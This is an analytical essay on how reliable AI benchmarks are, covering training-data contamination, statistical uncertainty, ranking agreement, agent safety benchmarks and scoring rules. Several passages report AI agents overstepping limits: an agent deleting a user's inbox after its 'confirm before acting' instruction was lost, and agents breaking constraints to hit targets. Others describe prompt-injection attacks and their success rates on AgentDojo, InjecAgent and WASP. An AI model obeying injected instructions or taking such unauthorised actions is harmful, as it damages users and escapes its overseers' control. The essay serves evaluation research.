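Contamination is the most direct form of familiarity, but outsiders can seldom measure it. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position: Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on how much their training data overlaps with tests. Olmo 3 is an exception. *Soft Contamination* searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all the data from its later training. It found items equivalent in meaning to every problem in MBPP and 76% of those in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, even though Olmo's developers had tried to filter out duplicates.

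In a further experiment, the researchers replaced only 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with rewritten MuSR items. The resulting model outscored one trained on clean data by 16.9 points on the original versions of those items and by 11.4 points on the rest of MuSR.

Researchers who don't have a model's training data can look for traces of it in the model's output. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models some solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing past the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, produced other test items that were not in the prompt, one with a typo from the original. Under a strict rule that required the full question and reference answer to match, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 80% of GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of HumanEval and under 1% of GSM8K.

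The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with every leaked item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. This adjustment is severe because a model gets no credit for a leaked item, even one it could have solved anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE fell from 91.2% to 17.2%, but only 19.9% of the items could still earn credit. It solved about 86% of those (17.2/19.9), compared with about 92% of the leaked items. The inflation on GSM8K may therefore be closer to 5 points than to the 74-point drop, although ERNIE could have trained on some items that it didn't recite.

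A cleaner test keeps the problem and changes its details. The best-known early example, GSM-Symbolic from 2024, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. Adding a single clause to a problem cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) used the same 100 problems and found that stronger models now largely handle changes in format and wording. They still do badly when the altered question has an impossible premise and the right response is to say it has no answer.

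The drops persist on harder problems. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each problem into a small program that generates new versions and calculates their answers. Every program had to reproduce the original answer when given the original numbers. Experts with doctorates checked and accepted all 220 items based on competition mathematics. The team then tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on the old and new versions.

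| Source of problems | Difficulty for these models | Circulation | Change in average accuracy on new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy | Very wide | +0.35 points |
| AIME 2024 | Hard | Wide | −14.2 points (84.5% to 70.3%) |
| AIME 2025 | Hard | Wide, for less time | About half the AIME 2024 drop |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard | Limited | Almost none |

All 16 models did worse on the new versions of AIME 2024. In some failures, the model reused a step from the original solution that the new numbers had made invalid.

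Cheng and colleagues' conclusion that familiarity caused the drop seems right, at least for a good part of it. The new numbers could instead be harder to work with than AIME's convenient originals, but the other rows make this explanation less likely. Beyond-AIME problems are at least as hard and went through the same process with almost no change in score, although 11 of the 100 new items only restated the original. AIME 2025 comes from the same competition as AIME 2024, so awkward numbers should have affected both years about equally. The size of the drop is less certain because each AIME set has only 30 problems.

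Newer models show similar drops on programming tasks. The MaxxBench benchmark makes small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 existing tasks. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran both versions, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the changes made the tasks harder, since there was no comparison set of little-known tasks. Other evidence points to familiarity, at least for Kimi K3.1 Pro. On nine of 63 tasks from another benchmark, it mentioned requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests, while its predecessor did so on one. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, connects contamination with OpenAI's decision to retire the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

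Applying the same discount to every model's score would be wrong. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of AIME problems in 13 ways and reported average drops of 3% for GPT-5.4, 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 52% for Claude 4.6 Opus, a result the paper treats as an anomaly. Some open models also lost about half their accuracy.

### Why 500 items can be worth 85

Similar items also make a score look more precise than it is. The usual standard error for a score s on n items is √(s(1 − s)/n), which assumes that every item supplies separate evidence. But a model that misunderstands one item in a scenario will probably misunderstand others. Survey researchers face the same problem when they interview several people from each village, and they correct for it with the design effect:

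design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of items in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between the marks of two items in the same cluster. The formula comes from the variance of a sum. If each mark has variance σ², the sum of m uncorrelated marks has variance mσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, which brings the variance to mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If a benchmark has 500 items in ten clusters of 50, and results within each cluster have a modest correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The items then provide as much evidence as 500/5.9, or about 85, independent ones. At a score of 80%, the standard error rises from 1.8 points to 4.3, and the 95% margin of error rises from about 3.5 points to 8.5. A 5-point lead that looked secure over another model may therefore be due to chance.

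Adding items to the existing clusters barely helps. Doubling each cluster to 100 items would make the test twice as long but raise the effective number of items only from 85 to 92, and with ten clusters that number could never exceed 100, however many items were added. Spreading the original 500 items over 20 clusters of 25 would raise it to 147. Few benchmarks publish an estimate of ρ, and ten clusters are too few to estimate it well.

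Experts working with Cheng and colleagues found no errors in 209 newly generated items, which puts the likely error rate below 1.4% if every item counts separately. The paper also gives a more cautious limit of 2.0% because the items came from only 149 original problems, a small example of good practice.

Whether the choice of items adds uncertainty depends on which of the two kinds of accuracy in NIST's February 2026 publication, AI 800-3, a claim concerns. For benchmark accuracy it adds none, and only the randomness in the model's answers matters. For generalised accuracy, an evaluator must also allow for having happened to pick these questions. For n unrelated questions with r runs of each, the two variances are roughly

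benchmark accuracy: W / (nr)

generalised accuracy: B / n + W / (nr)

where W is the average variation between runs of the same question and B is the variation in success rates between questions. Extra runs reduce only the part with W, so they can't make up for having too few questions.

NIST applied this reasoning to 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). The methods it used gave similar estimates of accuracy but different margins of error. The common formula, which treats each question as one observation, gave valid margins for generalised accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. As a result, two models can differ significantly on the test questions without good evidence that they differ on similar questions outside the test.

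NIST recommends considering a more elaborate method, the generalised linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It gave the narrowest margins for generalised accuracy but requires more assumptions. It also revealed differences between two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which models averaged about 83%. One has questions about simple tables, and the other has questions about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, models answered the same question more consistently from run to run, but their success varied more from question to question. Adding questions would therefore improve the precision of the table score more, while repeating runs would improve that of the logic score more.

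None of these methods corrects the weighting error, because generalised accuracy still measures accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark. If the coding benchmark had 500 items with the design effect of 5.9, the 95% interval around the model's 75% would run from about 66% to 84%, well above the software team's 50%.

### Do rankings survive?

Many people use benchmarks only to find out which model is better, and an error that affects all models equally wouldn't change the answer. Moritz Hardt defends this view in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He argues that accuracy figures don't carry over even between similar datasets, but model rankings often do, so rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks.

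Hardt's group built ImageNot, an image recognition dataset that matches the standard ImageNet in size and number of categories but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. The group took images from a noisy collection of web pages instead of having people curate them. The institute's *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that popular model designs, trained afresh on ImageNot, ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and that each design improved on earlier ones by a similar amount. *SHELF* (2026) ranked 24 embedding models by how well they identified the subjects of texts, and the order on its artificial data was similar to the order on two collections of real texts.

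Hardt does not extend this confidence to today's general-purpose language models. The image models in these comparisons all trained on the same data, whereas language models have had different and mostly unknown amounts of practice. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) compared the rankings of 61 models on 24 benchmarks using Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed about nearly one pair in four. After the researchers gave every model the same training for each benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or disagreement about one pair in eight.

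After this preparation, a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. If that factor is general ability, even a narrow benchmark predicts a good deal about performance elsewhere, but it may largely be model size. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such analyses is often a proxy for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. The 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and nearly any test will rank the largest above the smallest. Buyers usually choose between models of similar strength, on which tests agree less. *The Evaluation Blind Spot* found about twice as many independent patterns in the scores of a leaderboard's top tenth as in those of all its models.

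Equal preparation helps a company that plans to train a model further for its own task. Many users will instead use the model as released, and the paper acknowledges that they need to know how it performs in that form.

The weighting formula shows that a benchmark's ranking of two models will hold if they have similar strengths and weaknesses, because the errors in their scores cancel. If the models are good at different things, the ranking may not hold. Suppose a second coding model completes 70% of small fixes and 60% of new features. It scores 69% on the benchmark, behind the first model's 75%, but it would complete 64% of the software team's work, compared with 50% for the first. Rankings based on safety tests need particular care because they can conflict with one another.

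Stable rankings and correlated scores support some uses of a narrow benchmark, such as spotting large improvements or drawing up a shortlist, but they don't help with decisions that depend on a model's absolute performance. Two sets of scores can be perfectly correlated while one is always 25 points lower, and a company deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised needs to know which set applies to its own tasks.

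## Narrow scenarios in tests of agent safety

A company that plans to let an AI agent work unsupervised needs to know what the agent won't do as well as what it can do. Agents use tools to send emails, move money and delete files, and some of these actions can't be undone.

Narrow scenarios are a bigger problem in safety tests than in capability tests. Examples can prove that a model is able to do something. A model that has fixed 300 real bugs, for instance, can clearly fix some kinds of bug. But people read a safety test as evidence that an agent will not do something, and one failure in an untested situation is enough to prove them wrong.

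Few readers would infer from a high coding score that a model can draft contracts, but people tend to assume that an agent with no recorded failures in safety tests is also safe in untested situations. Suppose a benchmark covers 40% of the dangerous situations that an agent will meet, and the agent behaves safely in all of them. Its failure rate across all dangerous situations could still be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Anyone who reads the result as 0% is assuming that the agent is safe in the situations the benchmark doesn't cover.

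Prompt injection hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in the emails, web pages or files it reads. NIST reports that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted previously tested attacks of this kind much better than the earlier version did. But new attacks developed for the upgraded model succeeded far more often when staff at CAISI, NIST's AI centre, tried them.

### Forty benchmarks and ten risks

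In May 2026, Li, Fung and colleagues catalogued 40 agent safety benchmarks published since April 2023 in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*. They took ten categories of risk from earlier research and recorded which ones each benchmark was mainly designed to test. Some benchmarks count towards two categories, so the category totals add up to 49.

| Risk | Benchmarks mainly about it |
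|---|---|
| Harmful requests from the user | 4 |
| Prompt injection | 5 |
| Harmful mistakes in using tools | 5 |
| Breaking rules or norms to reach a goal | 4 |
| Interaction between several agents | 9 |
| Corrupted or lost memory | 7 |
| Harm to the agent's physical or digital surroundings | 3 |
| Loss of human control | 6 |
| Exposure of private data | 6 |
| Poor robustness and reliability | 0 |

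Li and colleagues distinguish between how many benchmarks address a risk and how varied the tests of that risk are. Nine of the ten risks have at least three benchmarks, but the tests can still be narrow. Interaction between agents has the most benchmarks, yet all nine run in sandboxes (isolated environments, often with artificial tools) and give the agents only a fixed set of tools. Six of the nine measure harm without measuring useful work, so an agent could score well by refusing every task. The three benchmarks about an agent's surroundings deal almost entirely with household robots and largely ignore harm to digital systems.

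The same concentration shows up across the whole collection of 40 benchmarks, which cover many sources of danger but nearly always in the same type of setting. The researchers sorted the benchmarks by where the danger comes from: 13 use malicious content in the environment, nine use other agents, eight use incentives or the structure of the task, six look for harmful tendencies in the agent itself and four use requests from the user. By the formula 1/Σp², where p is each category's share of the benchmarks, this is about 4.4 effective categories out of five. The researchers also rated realism on a five-level scale. They classed 34 benchmarks as sandboxed, while four run real tools in containers, one uses live websites and one has a language model imitate the tools, which gives only about 1.4 effective categories.

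Li and colleagues argue that narrow scenarios make agents look safer than they are. In OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, even when the user's request was harmless. In ToolEmu, where a language model imitates the tools, the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the benchmarks used different tasks and models, and the ToolEmu figure covers only the safest agent.

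A better argument for realism is that an agent may pass an artificial test only because it isn't competent enough to cause the harm. In WASP, the benchmark with live websites, prompt injections at least partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but agents often couldn't complete the attacker's task. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". This result offers little reassurance about the next model, which may be able to complete the task.

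These categories depend on judgement. One researcher assigned the risks, then three language models checked for mistakes. The models suggested no change to 99.1% of the 450 entries (which include five related works outside the main 40), but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the models were shown the researcher's answers, which may have influenced them. Some of the realism ratings are also debatable. The survey counts AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, among the four that use containers, although *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes tools that are short programs acting on invented data. Moving a few benchmarks between categories wouldn't change the overall pattern.

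### The missing tests of robustness

Seven benchmarks in the survey touch on robustness, but none is mainly about it. Robustness here means that an agent behaves safely when someone rewords the request, when an early mistake affects later steps, or when the model invents a fact and acts on it. Rewordings are especially useful in a safety test because an attacker can keep trying. An agent that resists 95% of phrasings has about a 64% chance of giving way at least once in 20 independent attempts (1 − 0.95²⁰).

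Small changes in the wording of an attack can greatly change how often it succeeds. Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o with messages that told it to carry out an attacker's task before the user's. The attack succeeded in 47.7% of cases when the message correctly named both the model and the user, and in 45.8% when it said only "the model" and "the user". When the message got the user's name wrong, the rate fell to 23.2%. An evaluator who tested only that last version would have thought GPT-4o was about half as vulnerable to this attack.

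The results also varied between settings. Attacks succeeded in 92% of cases in a simulated workplace chat, where the attacker controlled much of what the agent read. One attack in the travel-booking setting never succeeded. It required the agent both to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and to email the user's personal details to the attacker, and the agent often did only one of the two. An average over all settings would hide both extremes from a company that wanted to use the agent for workplace chat.

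Another gap in the tests is the accidental loss of safety instructions. When an agent on a long job runs out of room for its instructions and history, the software summarises what came before, and the summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite a February 2026 incident in which an agent called OpenClaw began deleting a user's inbox despite being told to ask first. The survey includes seven benchmarks that cover memory, but none tests whether safety instructions survive this kind of summary. Six of the seven focus on memory, and all six study deliberate attacks.

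### Ranking 12 models on four benchmarks

To find out whether the choice of benchmark affects which models look safe, Li and colleagues tested 12 models on four benchmarks:

- **AgentHarm** asks agents to carry out harmful tasks. The researchers used 50 tasks, with GPT-5.4 as the judge.
- **AgentDojo** tests resistance to prompt injection. They used up to 50 cases from each of five settings.
- **InjecAgent** also tests resistance to prompt injection. They used 50 cases with strengthened attacks, because the standard attacks almost never worked on most of the models.
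- **ODCV-Bench** tests whether agents break ethical, legal or safety constraints to meet a performance target. They used results for 40 scenarios in two versions each, graded by a panel of judge models.

The table gives the published rates of unsafe behaviour for eight of the models.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 100% | 0% | 24% |
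| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 100% | 0% | 45% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 4% | 50% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10% | 50% | 0% | 39% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20% | 97% | 0% | 30% |
| Grok 4.20 | 74% | 40% | 2% | 67% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92% | 42% | 16% |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for the least safe on AgentDojo.

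The researchers summarised the agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, a number from 0 to 1. To calculate it, rank the n models on each of m benchmarks and add up each model's ranks to get a total, Rᵢ. If the benchmarks agree, one model will collect all the low ranks and another all the high ones, so the totals will be far apart. If the benchmarks conflict, the totals will be similar. With R̄ as the average total and no ties,

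W = 12 Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)]

W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if every model has the same total. Unrelated rankings don't give 0, however, because some models will do well on several benchmarks by luck. Their expected W is 1/m, or 0.25 for four benchmarks. W also determines the average rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks:

average correlation = (mW − 1) / (m − 1)

Li and colleagues report a W of 0.10 for the 11 models with complete results, which corresponds to an average correlation of (0.4 − 1)/3, or −0.2. The lowest possible average for four rankings is about −0.33, so the benchmarks tended to disagree more than unrelated rankings usually would. The reported p-value of 0.94 means unrelated rankings would produce at least this much agreement 94% of the time.

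The researchers correctly conclude from their numbers that there is no evidence of agreement, but they go too far in calling the rankings "essentially unrelated". With four benchmarks and 11 models, W must reach about 0.46, equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.28, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the experiment could easily miss a weaker relationship.

It had even less power in practice because InjecAgent barely ranked the models. None of its 50 attacks worked on ten of the 11 models, and one worked on Grok 4.20, so the benchmark's whole ranking depends on a single response. W excludes Llama 4 Maverick, the only model with a high InjecAgent score, because it couldn't complete AgentHarm. The rounded rates in the paper give a W of about 0.19 after the usual correction for ties, nearly twice the reported value but still below 0.25.

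Small samples also make the models' ranking on AgentHarm unreliable. Apart from Grok 4.20, the models had failure rates of 4% to 20%, or two to ten failures in 50 tasks. The 95% intervals for those two extremes, 1% to 13% and 11% to 33%, overlap slightly. Even no failures in 50 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 7%.

The benchmarks also test different risks. Li and colleagues describe the results as contradictory, but a model can refuse harmful requests from its user and still obey harmful instructions in an email. A company could use both findings to decide which protections it needs. Two benchmarks' results would be contradictory only if they differed on the same risk. AgentDojo and InjecAgent come close, since both test prompt injection. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted every attack on InjecAgent but apparently fell for every attack on AgentDojo.

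### A possible reversal in the AgentDojo results

The 100% rates may simply be a calculation error. The study calculated AgentDojo's attack success rate as 1 minus a recorded value called "security", which is correct if that value is the share of attacks the agent resisted. If it is the share that succeeded, all the rates in the column are inverted, and the three models resisted every attack.

The benchmark's documentation supports both readings. Debenedetti and colleagues write that the security function checks whether the attacker's goal "has been met", so in the original version a positive result means a successful attack. The study appears to have used a later version from the UK government's evaluation collection, because its scripts are named after the software that runs that collection and its settings match. The documentation for this version, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, defines security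 as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but then adds the opposite measure, "targeted attack success rate", in brackets.

The 100% attack success rates are surprising because much older models from the same companies did better in published results. With this version and a similar type of attack, Inspect Evals reports success rates of 8.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 31.4% against GPT-4o. The newer models also resisted all 50 attacks on InjecAgent.

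But some evidence supports the numbers as published. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones failed to complete the attacker's task. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the three models are very capable and follow every instruction, including injected ones. Llama 4 Maverick's results also fit the published direction better. It did worst on InjecAgent, but reversing the column would give it an attack success rate of only 8% on AgentDojo.

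The study's own check can't resolve the question. The researchers found that four of the five AgentDojo settings ranked the models similarly and took this as confirmation that the vulnerability was genuine, but the settings would also agree with one another if they were all reversed.

The direction of the AgentDojo column therefore remains unsettled, and it affects the study's main finding. Reversing the column would raise W, calculated from the rounded rates with the correction for ties, from about 0.19 to 0.56 (p ≈ 0.01). The average correlation would be about 0.4, indicating moderate agreement. The study's strongest correlation, −0.53 between AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, would become +0.53. Grok 4.20 would account for much of the agreement, because it would be the least safe of the 11 models included in W on all four benchmarks. Without it, the remaining models would all tie on InjecAgent,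 and the other three benchmarks would have an average correlation of only about 0.2.

Comparing one transcript with its recorded value would probably answer the question. The researchers released their scripts and summaries but not the full logs, which take up about 700 megabytes. Until someone makes that comparison, the experiment is weak evidence about whether safety rankings agree, though the survey of 40 benchmarks doesn't depend on it.

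### Scenarios written by models

Writing realistic safety scenarios by hand is slow, so some researchers have language models draft them. Petrova and Burden (2026) built the 904 scenarios in *Pressure Reveals Character* partly this way. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for research studies. They started with a list of 37 behaviours in six categories, such as honesty and resistance to manipulation. They based the list on real incidents, earlier attempts to provoke failures, research papers and AI companies' safety documents.

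The scenarios came from three sources. Bloom, an open-source tool, analyses the description of a behaviour and then generates a range of situations that might bring it out. Petri, another tool, holds adversarial conversations with a model to look for worrying behaviour. The researchers wrote the rest by hand, basing them on documented incidents. People reviewed all the machine-generated scenarios for realism, difficulty and fit with the intended behaviour.

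Each finished scenario describes a simulated user, the course of a conversation, and which responses count as good or bad. In one, the model has correctly pointed out a flaw in a business plan, and the user objects, citing experience with a startup accelerator. The model passes if it maintains its criticism and fails if it defers to the user's claimed authority. Some scenarios add pressure only if the model wavers at first, so the same scenario can produce quite different conversations with different models.

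To check realism, 100 people with experience of AI rated a sample of 100 scenarios, with five ratings for each. On a scale from 1 to 5, the averages were 4.35 for clarity, 4.23 for relevance, 4.17 for fit with the intended behaviour, 3.91 for naturalness and 3.86 for plausibility. Petrova and Burden call the overall average of 4.10 "overall realism", but it includes clarity and relevance, which a scenario can have without being realistic. The average for naturalness and plausibility alone is about 3.9, which is still good, particularly since some scenarios are deliberate attacks that ordinary users would rarely attempt.

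None of the five ratings measures variety. A rater could find each of 20 scenarios plausible even if all 20 were about an impatient manager with a deadline. A generator may well reuse the same plots, professions and ways of applying pressure, and human reviewers who judge one scenario at a time could easily miss the repetition. They can also remove bad scenarios without noticing which kinds are missing. Researchers could look for repetition by counting near-duplicates, comparing sets from different generators, or having experts sort the scenarios into kinds. Without such a check, 904 scenarios might cover 904 different situations or far fewer with the details changed.

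Gaikwad argues more broadly that an automated method can search a list of harms very thoroughly but is unlikely to detect that the list is incomplete. Bloom, for example, can produce many scenarios for each of the 37 behaviours, but people chose those behaviours. A language model can also suggest new categories, so the argument is stronger against tools that work from a fixed list than against automation in general.

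The study found far more agreement between its tests than the experiment on four benchmarks did. Among 24 models, those that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on the others, with self-preservation as the main exception. Petrova and Burden interpret this as a general alignment factor, similar to general intelligence in people.

This may be partly right, but the tests also had much in common. They all came from one team, were mostly conversations, and used the same main judge model, Claude Opus 4.5. A model that handles this style of test well, or that the judge tends to favour, would get higher scores on many behaviours at once. The researchers compared the judge with human raters on 50 scenarios, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84. But the judge and the raters often gave different reasons for a failure. Their agreement on which bad behaviours they had seen was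 only 0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The set includes 75 scenarios labelled "robustness", but these mainly test whether an agent resists attacks and manipulative instructions. They don't fill the gap in the survey, which concerns whether an agent behaves consistently when someone rewords a request and whether its mistakes build up over several steps.

### Languages and cultures

Li and colleagues found that agent safety benchmarks define harm from an overwhelmingly Western, English-speaking perspective. None of the 40 benchmarks they examined systematically tests whether judgements about safety change with language, culture or legal system. A set of scenarios can therefore look varied in every other way and still be written as if all users lived in much the same place.

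Most of the evidence about what narrow scenarios miss comes from chat models. In Gaikwad's experiment with translated requests, described earlier, all the unsafe responses came in the five languages other than English. In those languages, 12% to 24% of responses were unsafe when the request came with background material, compared with 2% to 8% for plain requests. A test made only of plain requests would have made the difference between languages look much smaller.

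Each of those rates is uncertain. Only 25 requests included background material, so Yoruba's 24% is six responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the software's labels. Machine translation may also have distorted the results in either direction. It can garble a request, and it tends to remove the slang, euphemisms and mixing of languages that real users might use to get around a model's safeguards.

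The experiment also showed how incompetence can look like safety. Gaikwad originally included requests to reproduce copyrighted song lyrics. The model reproduced the lyrics in English but not in Yoruba, because it couldn't write fluent Yoruba lyrics. Counting this failure as good behaviour would have made the model look safer in Yoruba than in English, so Gaikwad removed these requests from the results.

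Larger studies that Gaikwad cites support the same general conclusion. UbuntuGuard used questions from 155 experts in African countries and found that English-centred benchmarks overstate how safe models are in other languages. MM-ART reported up to 195% more safety failures in longer non-English conversations than in single English requests. That comparison changes both language and length, so language may account for only part of the increase.

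Developers can fix some of these problems after release, and may already have done so. In an earlier study that Gaikwad cites, researchers got GPT-4 to produce harmful responses in 79% of cases in 2023, compared with the 9% that Gaikwad found outside English, although the models and methods differ. But such fixes depend on someone reporting the failure. Databases of AI incidents rely mainly on English-language news, so developers are also less likely to hear about the harms that English benchmarks miss.

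Medicine has had a similar problem with pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. A 2020 study that Gaikwad cites found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal. The devices had been in use for decades by then, and researchers had documented the effect years earlier.

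Results from chat models may not carry over directly to agents, whose tasks can combine languages, tools and laws in ways that chat tests don't. An agent might take instructions in English from a user in Nairobi, read a supplier's email in Swahili and make a payment under Kenyan law. A hidden instruction could be in either language, and an action that is routine in one country may be illegal in another. Translating an English benchmark would change the language of the request but leave the email, the payment system and the law the same.

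## What a transparent scoring rule discloses

The AgentDojo results remain in doubt because of how "security" is defined. Scoring rules contain many such definitions, and readers can't interpret a score without knowing them.

### The parts of a scoring rule

A scoring rule has at least nine parts. For each part, the table gives a question that readers can't answer if the evaluator doesn't disclose that part.

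| Part | What readers can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Reference answers | Does "Fancy Bear" count if the reference answer is "APT28", another name for the same hacking group? |
| Answer extraction | If a response contains two numbers, which one does the software mark? |
| Partial credit | Do three correct choices out of four earn 0, 0.75 or something else? |
| Judge model | Which model graded the responses, in which version and with what instructions? |
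| Refusals, errors and timeouts | Do these count as wrong, or does the evaluator try again or ignore them? |
| Number of attempts | Did the model succeed on its only attempt or on the best of five? |
| Excluded items | How many items did the evaluator drop, and why? |
| Averaging | Does a category with 1,000 items count ten times as much as one with 100? |
| Pass threshold | Is a grade of 7 out of 10 a pass? |

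In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of such choices on eight cybersecurity benchmarks and 10 models. They recorded nine settings for each benchmark, including some that affect the model's output rather than its grading. They couldn't reproduce 44 of the 72 settings from the documentation alone.

How answers were extracted made some of the biggest differences to scores. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% on RedSage-Bench when its output had to match the reference answer exactly, but 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. The benchmark reports both measures and doesn't specify which is the main one.

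Extraction software can also fail much more often on one model than on another. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that simple text patterns failed to find an answer in 97.6% of the smallest EuroLLM model's responses to a set of science questions, but in almost none of a larger version's. Such failures can reverse a ranking. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Gemma-3-27B scored 80% on MMLU and Qwen-3-32B scored 79% when text patterns extracted the answers, but human graders gave them 80% and 85%. But when *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its extraction of Korean answers, the rankings within each category stayed nearly the same.

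A full description of an extraction method can be short. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists five text patterns in the order the software tries them, then a fallback for when none matches. It also gives the settings and prompt for a language model that extracts the answer separately, and states that the model's result takes priority.

Technical errors can look like wrong answers. The SecEval benchmark limited answers to five tokens (short pieces of text), but the service running GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed. The scoring code treated the error messages as answers and found a few letters that happened to be correct, so GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%. When Berriche and colleagues raised the limit to 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

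Excluding unreadable answers can inflate a score. In a task about the causes of software vulnerabilities, the scoring code could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 answers, and both were correct. The benchmark ignores unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100%. Counting them as wrong would have given 0.2%. Neither number is a good measure of the model's knowledge, since it scored 70.9% under the researchers' standardised procedure. Readers can rarely check for this problem. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) cites an audit of 50 code repositories, none of which reported failed or skipped runs.

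Attempts are easy to confuse with retries. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform with 46 tests of safety, security and privacy. The platform runs each prompt once but retries up to five times if the connection fails. The phrase "up to five attempts" could mean retrying after a lost connection or after a wrong answer, and only the latter gives the model a second chance at the question.

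The platform also shows how averaging affects rankings. It groups the tests into nine areas, and the model listed as GPT-5 (GPT-5 mini, according to an appendix) comes first when all nine have equal weight. The researchers tried six sets of weights for different uses, and four models came first with at least one set. GPT-4o ranked first of the 15 models with the weights for research and 14th with those for coding assistants.

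On a benchmark with a pass mark, a one-point change in a grade can turn a fail into a pass. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), removing the list of valid scores from a judge's prompt moved about 30% of the grades by one point.

### Ten outputs under three rules

Suppose a benchmark asks a model to find the monthly rent and the notice period in each of ten rental contracts and enter them in a form with two fields. The model sometimes writes a sentence instead of filling in the form, and it sometimes refuses because it regards the request as legal advice. Three evaluators mark the same ten outputs:

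| Output | Number | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts correct, in the form | 4 | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Both facts correct, in a sentence | 2 | 0 | 1 each | 1 each |
| One fact correct, in the form | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Refusal | 2 | 0 | 0 | Excluded |
| Both facts wrong, in the form | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | **10** | **4/10 = 40%** | **6.5/10 = 65%** | **6.5/8 = 81%** |

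Each rule is reasonable for some purpose. Rule A suits a property company whose software can only use complete forms. Rule B suits a tenant who will read the answer and doesn't mind how the model presents it. Rule C suits a researcher who wants to know how well the model reads contracts when it attempts the task.

The three choices, about refusals, formatting and partial credit, can be combined in eight ways, which give the first model eight different scores between 40% and 81%. A second model that filled in six forms correctly and got four entirely wrong would score 60% under all eight rules. It would beat the first model under Rule A and lose to it under Rules B and C.

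### Transparency, correctness, reproducibility and open items

When a scoring rule is public, other researchers can find its mistakes. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) examined a public answer extractor for maths problems in several languages. The code treated every full stop as a decimal point, but in German a full stop usually separates thousands, so the code could misread a correct answer of "1.200" (twelve hundred).

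Readers can also dispute the reasoning behind a public rule. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) openly excludes responses that its software can't read, which made up 1.3% of a sample of 500. It argues that the failures come from the models rather than the software. That seems a better reason to count these responses as wrong than to exclude them, and a reader who agrees knows which rule to change.

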